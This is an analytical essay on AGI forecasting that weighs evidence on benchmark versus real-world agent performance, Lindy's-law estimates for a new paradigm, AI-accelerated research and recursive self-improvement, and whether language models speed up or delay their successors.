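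Ruthenis did not expect longer chains of thought to solve mathematics. He thought the returns might be too small for the cost, and that success at finding a new direction in mathematics is not easy to check. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only two of 68 Erdős problems, so mathematics is not solved. But *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that its models took 88 hours to produce it. Ruthenis wrote that if models did solve mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold.

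His prediction that reinforcement learning would not generalise far beyond easily checked tasks has held up best. He thought that workarounds such as using AI systems as judges would give only a one-off improvement. In November 2026 METR tested models on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are still weak at such work, but not whether they have stopped improving at it.

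He also predicted that models would fail outside the environments they were trained in, because he thought they were competent only near problems in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against this, at least for short games. Similarly, he expected agents to lose their way once a project became too complex for the patterns they had memorised. He was wrong about the pace of improvement. He thought agents had barely improved since GPT-3.5 and that extending their reach would be very expensive, but the measured length of tasks they can complete has grown from minutes to days.

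He expected reports of AI systems making discoveries by themselves to turn out to be misleading or selective. In one earlier example, scientists had chosen a problem they knew was promising and then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list. The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme claim fits his prediction, but the Erdős results do not, because they include the failures.

Ruthenis expected that by the end of 2025 the evidence would make his view hard to dispute. Opinion moved toward his view that autumn but has since moved back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's November report on Anthropic led many people to expect AGI sooner. Ruthenis's main prediction, that AGI will require a different approach and probably arrive in the 2030s, can't yet be judged.

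### Flat success on real research tasks

Ruthenis doubted METR's chart because its tasks were much cleaner than real work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites data that support him, from a September 2026 OpenAI report on how often the company's agents completed tasks for its own researchers. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July was close to the average. In METR's earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours.

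Naam thinks success on real research tasks was flat while benchmark scores rose. But OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that over the same period agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and "succeeding at them more often".

In November OpenAI published newer figures in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, estimated success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam then calculated that the 80% horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 80%, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. So the horizon was still very short even though success on longer tasks had at least doubled.

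Both can be true because they describe different parts of the same curve. Suppose 15% of requests fail whichever model handles them, because the request is unclear or a tool is broken. Even a perfect model would then succeed only 85% of the time, and a model that failed 6% of the remaining requests would fall below 80%. The 80% horizon would barely rise even if models improved greatly on long tasks. Naam's figure of 16 minutes already includes his attempt to correct for such failures, so they don't explain all of the gap unless he greatly underestimated them.

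A model's overall success rate can also stay flat or fall as the model improves, because people may delegate harder tasks to it. If a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 80% of its tasks are easy, its overall success rate is 78%. If a better model succeeds on 95% and 50%, but users trust it with more difficult work and only 60% of its tasks are easy, its overall rate is 77%. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Changes in delegation can also make a model seem to improve more than it has. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of its improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

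Naam has better evidence for a gap between performance on tests and at work than for a plateau. He estimates that horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones. Part of this gap comes from differences in how task length is measured. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this could reduce the ratio to about three, although ten is the upper end of the estimate. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. If that continues for another year or two, it will be a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates from benchmarks.

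### Whether benchmarks select for what models do well

Naam thinks this is because researchers prefer tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than most work. Developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains models on what the tests measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's chart, already reported much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. Code that passes every test can still be unfit to use, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

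Designers also select in the opposite direction, usually building a new benchmark from tasks that current models fail, as with ARC-AGI-3. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, one participant challenged sceptics to design a test that models would not master before some crucial innovation, and said that models kept mastering the tests people tried. Another replied that such tests still suit language models, because nobody uses benchmarks whose tasks are hard to check. He suggested having models play new games against people, find and complete freelance jobs, or study at a remote university until they graduate. A METR researcher agreed that his own work had this limitation and said he would like to measure the first two.

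ARC-AGI-3 is close to the first suggestion, and models improved on it faster than on almost any earlier test. Work that involves other people is still harder to measure. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes attempts to measure it, including simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

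How easily a program can check a task does not fully explain whether agents succeed at it, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models, even though programs can test much of that code. The code may be hard to write because it has to work with many parts of a large system, which is closer to Ruthenis's point about complexity.

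Benchmarks seem to favour what language models do well, and their scores overstate how much real work the models can do. That weakens the case for imminent AGI, but it doesn't show that progress has plateaued. Scores on a biased benchmark can still rise because models are improving, and both OpenAI's internal figures and METR's results on longer tasks are rising.

### When a research field runs short of improvements

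A field can slow down even if every test is sound. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to The Korea Times. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. If it had stopped adding them, progress would have slowed sharply, even though the physics of chips would have been the same.

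AI research may follow a similar course. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress costs more than the last. This is evidence for an eventual practical limit, but it doesn't show when spending will stop keeping up with those costs.

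METR found no sign that progress was about to plateau. After more than two months of access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Its estimate of the speedup relies on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with the addition of models Anthropic had not released.

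How much a future slowdown would show depends on where improvements come from. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis argued that major advances come from new lines of work, just as the aeroplane did not come from gradual improvements to carriages. If so, long quiet periods are normal and are weak evidence about whether another advance will follow. One critic replied that most progress consists of many small gains, citing a project that cut the training time of a small language model 15-fold through 21 separate innovations. If the critic is right, a long stall would be more worrying, because many independent sources of improvement would have to stop at once. The quiet period in neural network research in the 1970s lasted for years and still ended with a better training method.

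### What each side should accept as refutation

Continued progress weakens the case for a practical limit more than the case for a theoretical one. A system that can never reach a certain goal may still improve for years. If time horizons were going to double every four months until they reached one month and then stop for good, the chart up to that point would look the same as it would with no limit. A practical limit would make the next improvements too expensive, so each affordable improvement counts against it.

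*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, forecasts that horizons will probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, but the forecast period has another year left. Someone who believes in a practical limit can also point out that progress may be getting expensive. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

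That person should change their mind if success rates on messy work kept rising as fast as benchmark scores for several years, while the cost of each completed task stayed level or fell. One sign of this would be a success rate above 80% in OpenAI's figures for tasks of four to eight hours, with researchers still delegating the same kinds of task.

Anyone who believes in a theoretical limit needs to say in advance which system it applies to and what that system will never do. Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra does this. When a participant asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, another complained that the tests on his list already amounted to AGI. A third defended the list, arguing that people have often wrongly assumed that a task such as chess requires general intelligence, so only very demanding tests are safe, even if this means that nobody sees AGI coming until the last moment.

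The defence is consistent, but if models would be just as likely to pass every lesser test whether or not they have a theoretical limit, then their failures on those tests aren't evidence for the limit either.

People who deny any limit should also say what would change their minds. They should take a practical limit seriously if progress slowed on several valid tests, including messy ones, while spending kept growing. A theoretical limit would become more likely if models stayed far below people on a task that most people find easy, even after computing power had grown a hundredfold and several training methods had been tried. Even then, they could reasonably ask why the next method would fail too. Minsky and Papert could explain why single-layer perceptrons would fail, but could only guess about networks with more layers.

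## Whether language models could lead to general intelligence without becoming it

Work on language models could help produce general intelligence even if the models can never become generally intelligent themselves. They could do part of the research that finds a better method, or become a component of the system that uses it. A successor to language models could also use their data centres and the skills of the people who run them. Similarly, researchers trained the networks that made deep learning famous on graphics chips designed for video games.

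The opposing view is that language models will delay general intelligence by drawing people and money away from other methods.

### Alexander's argument

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander made a case of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He accepted for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asked how big a change it would have to be.

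Alexander's list of landmark advances includes neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), transformers (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chains of thought (2024). He treats the list as an evolutionary tree, on which AGI and today's chatbots share some common ancestor. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. LeCun thinks the field went wrong after deep learning, when it turned to language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects AGI to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Alexander says that on either view the missing advance is about as large as the transformer or deep learning.

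To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for t years will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that the wait continues for more than x further years is

$$P(X > x) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the probability of still waiting for an equally large advance after x more years is 9/(9 + x). This probability falls to one half at x = 9, so the median wait is nine years. It falls to 75% at x = 3, so there is a 25% chance that the advance arrives within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, 16 replaces nine in the formula, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance of arrival within about five.

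Alexander concludes that someone who expects a new paradigm should still put a 25% chance on it arriving within three to five years, about as long as believers in language models expect AGI to take. The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 81.

### What the dates depend on

Lindy's law can look like numerology, but it follows from a simple model. Suppose large advances arrive at a constant average rate that nobody knows, with every order of magnitude equally likely at the start. If the only evidence is one advance and the quiet years since, the result is exactly the formula above. With n comparable advances, the oldest of them t years ago, it becomes

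$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{t}{t+x}\right)^{n}$$

This makes it possible to check how much depends on the choice of advances:

| Advances that count as comparable | 25% point | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Deep learning and transformers | 2.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and transformers | 5.9 years | 15.3 years |
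| The four most recent on Alexander's list | 1.2 years | 3 years |

The medians differ by a factor of five, so the formula is of little use for predicting when the advance is most likely to come. But every row gives at least a 25% chance that it comes within six years, which is enough for Alexander to show that "a new paradigm" doesn't mean "the distant future".

Someone who applied the rule in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected the next advance around 1985, but on Alexander's list it came in 2010. The formula gave a wait that long a probability of 9/43, or about 21%, so the case doesn't refute the rule, though it does count against his suggestion that Lindy's law is a useful upper bound. He thinks the growing number of researchers makes up for the growing difficulty of discoveries, as it did for decades in the chip industry, and that AI systems will add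 to the number of researchers.

The calculation also assumes that one advance is enough for AGI, which is a bigger weakness. If AGI needs two of the same size, the model above gives a probability of (x/(9 + x))² that both arrive within x years. That is 6% within three years and 25% within nine, and the median wait rises to almost 22 years. The AAAI panel named several gaps in current systems, and nobody knows whether one advance would close them all. The next large advance could also be in something AGI doesn't need.

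### From an idea to a working system

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks the next delay between a new method and a working system would be shorter, because developers spent most of those years scaling up and the scale now exists. If someone found a new method in 2030, a leading company could quickly use it to train a model the size of a human brain. If the delay were five years again, the year by which he gives a 25% chance of a working system would move from 2029 to 2034, and the year by which he gives a 50% chance would move from 2035 to 2040.

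How much of the existing equipment a successor could use depends on the method. Transformers suit current chips because they train in parallel, but a system that learns by acting has to wait for the results of its actions, and more chips don't make a robot's arm move or a customer decide any faster. Simulated worlds avoid the wait, but somebody has to build them. Backpropagation is a discouraging precedent for how quickly a new method becomes useful. Its best-known description appeared in 1986, 24 years before 2010, Alexander's date for modern deep learning. Much of the delay was a wait for faster computers and more data, though, and a new method might already have the computers and lack only the data.

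Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that new paradigms have tended to let progress continue after old ones stopped turning scale into results. If language models stop improving, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already have, and then progress to resume at about the old rate. The events of late 2024 fit this description, since OpenAI had already previewed a reasoning model when reports of disappointing training runs appeared. But that model was still a language model with a new stage of training. It shows that companies can quickly extend what they have, which is easier than replacing it.

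### How much AI research the models do

Alexander expects AI systems to speed up the search for new methods. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far this has gone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which a model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below it, at which the model does large portions of a task under close direction. None of it was fully autonomous, which would require the system to identify the problem itself.

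Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who carries out the work, but a person who writes the high-level prompt has already decided what to investigate.

AI has sped up research less than these shares suggest. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It says that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The article also reports that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and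 that in informal polls some employees thought they were working up to 12 times faster.

Output of code has grown far more than the pace of research. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes, says that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code is not the same as more progress, but even a true 45-fold speedup in coding would have a limited effect on the whole. If coding had been half the work and the other half stayed as slow as before, research would go

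$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/45} \approx 1.96$$

times as fast. People are part of the slow half. An Anthropic study found that AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

### Whether agents can answer an open question

Finding a successor to language models would take open-ended research as well as engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do such research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The researchers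 who wrote the papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering by themselves, including hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also similar to the original authors'. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent concluded that no useful signal existed after the few it tried failed, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

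AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the work. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing direction, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

A search for a new paradigm depends on this judgement, because a good new idea may fail its first few tests. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also note that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a metric.

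Agents are much better at improving a numerical score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step, which is easier than choosing a whole research direction.

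### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, progress might keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong each link in this loop would have to be. In their simplest calibration, the loop sustains itself if

$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

Here r is the percentage gain in the efficiency of training methods from 1% more research effort. They put it at about 1, because they assume that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The number c measures how much the models improve as methods become more efficient. It is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index. The remaining factor, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The loop therefore sustains itself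 if u is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

To estimate u, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025 and scored 16 points lower on the index. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the employees' own impressions.

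The estimate averages over a period in which the effect was growing, so the current value may be higher. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. But the stepping-stone argument doesn't depend on a self-sustaining loop. If research doubled in speed and then got no faster, researchers would still find a successor sooner.

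Which kind of research speeds up matters more. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues show how such progress can run out. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and agents can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's cost by 90% lowers the total cost by 45%. Making the stage free lowers the total by 50%, and the agents can't reduce it any further.

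According to the paper, it is plausible that agents will keep improving on benchmarks while remaining worse at major breakthroughs, such as methods that let a model learn efficiently in a new environment. That would leave the gap that Byrnes and Sutton describe. But the paper also says that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover such a method along the way, including one that updates a model's weights during use.

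People can use the agents in the meantime. A researcher with an unusual idea used to need engineers to test it, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did engineering well. Critics of language models can use this help too, and the agents don't need good ideas of their own to provide it.

### How language models could delay their successor

In his interview with Patel, Sutton said he expects the opposite. Language models get better as developers put more human knowledge into them, which feels like progress, but he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He called the field "subject to bandwagons and fashions" and fears that by then researchers will be "locked into the human knowledge approach".

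Lock-in can happen even when every company acts rationally. A new method usually starts out worse than a mature one, so a company that compares the two this year will choose the mature one, and next year, after the mature method has improved further, it will do so again. The new method might turn out better if it received the same investment, but no single company gains by funding it through the years when it is still worse.

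The way AI methods improve with scale makes this worse. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that much past progress in training methods has paid off mainly in very large training runs. As an extreme case, they consider a model in which capability C depends on the quality of the method A and the computing power T like this:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With T = 10, methods of quality 10 and 1,000 both give C = 100, so a small laboratory would see no difference between them. With T = 1,000, the better method gives C = 1,000,000 and the other gives 10,000. If the successor to language models is like this, only the companies with the largest data centres could discover its advantage, and those companies have committed themselves to language models.

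François Chollet told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He blamed the company for ending the open publication of leading research and for starting an enthusiasm for language models that left little attention for anything else. LeCun similarly says that the big companies all pursue the same approach because none wants to fall behind.

History offers some support, since neural networks eventually outperformed the rule-based approach that had overshadowed them in the 1970s. But no one can observe how AI would have developed without ChatGPT, so Chollet's figure of five to ten years is an informed guess. Enthusiasm for language models has also multiplied the money and people in the whole field, and some of both have gone to rival approaches. LeCun developed his approach for years at Meta while the company was also building language models,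 and he has since founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to build systems based on world models. Chollet co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that combines deep learning with an automated search for programs.

Alexander's essay partly supports the sceptics. He writes that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. He forecasts a few months' confusion, assuming that good proposals will be "lying around" when the companies need them. Somebody has to develop those proposals while language models are doing well, and according to the lock-in argument, too few people will do so.

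### Where the two sides differ

Part of the disagreement is about how different the successor must be, because that determines how much it could take over from language models.

| Possible successor | Who has proposed or described it | What it could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that also learns from experience during use | Patel | Almost everything, including the trained model |
| A deep learning system that predicts abstract states of the world | LeCun | Chips, data centres, video collections and much of the training software |
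| Deep learning combined with other methods | Marcus, Chollet | Chips and some trained networks, as components |
| A system that learns continually from its own actions and has no separate training phase | Sutton | Chips, though perhaps neither the text nor the models trained on it |

Even LeCun's approach is close to current practice, since V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers. If he is right about what AGI needs, most of the investment in language models would still be useful. Sutton, as Patel summarizes him, thinks a system able to learn on the job would make the current approach obsolete. Such a system would therefore draw much less on language models, though it would still need a great deal of computing power.

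They also disagree about whether language models help people find the successor or crowd it out, which could be measured. Suppose that without the boom, 1,000 researchers would be working on other methods. With it, the field has 10,000 researchers, but 95% work on language models, which leaves 500. If AI tools make each of them 1.5 times as productive, they do the work of 750 people, and the boom has delayed the successor. If the tools double their productivity, the boom has made no difference, and if they more than double it, the boom speeds up the search. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, includes values below and above 2, and researchers elsewhere, with fewer chips and less access to the best models, may gain less. It is also unclear whether the boom has reduced the number of people working on other methods. If it has raised that number, the crowding-out argument would have to rest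 on their lack of computing power.
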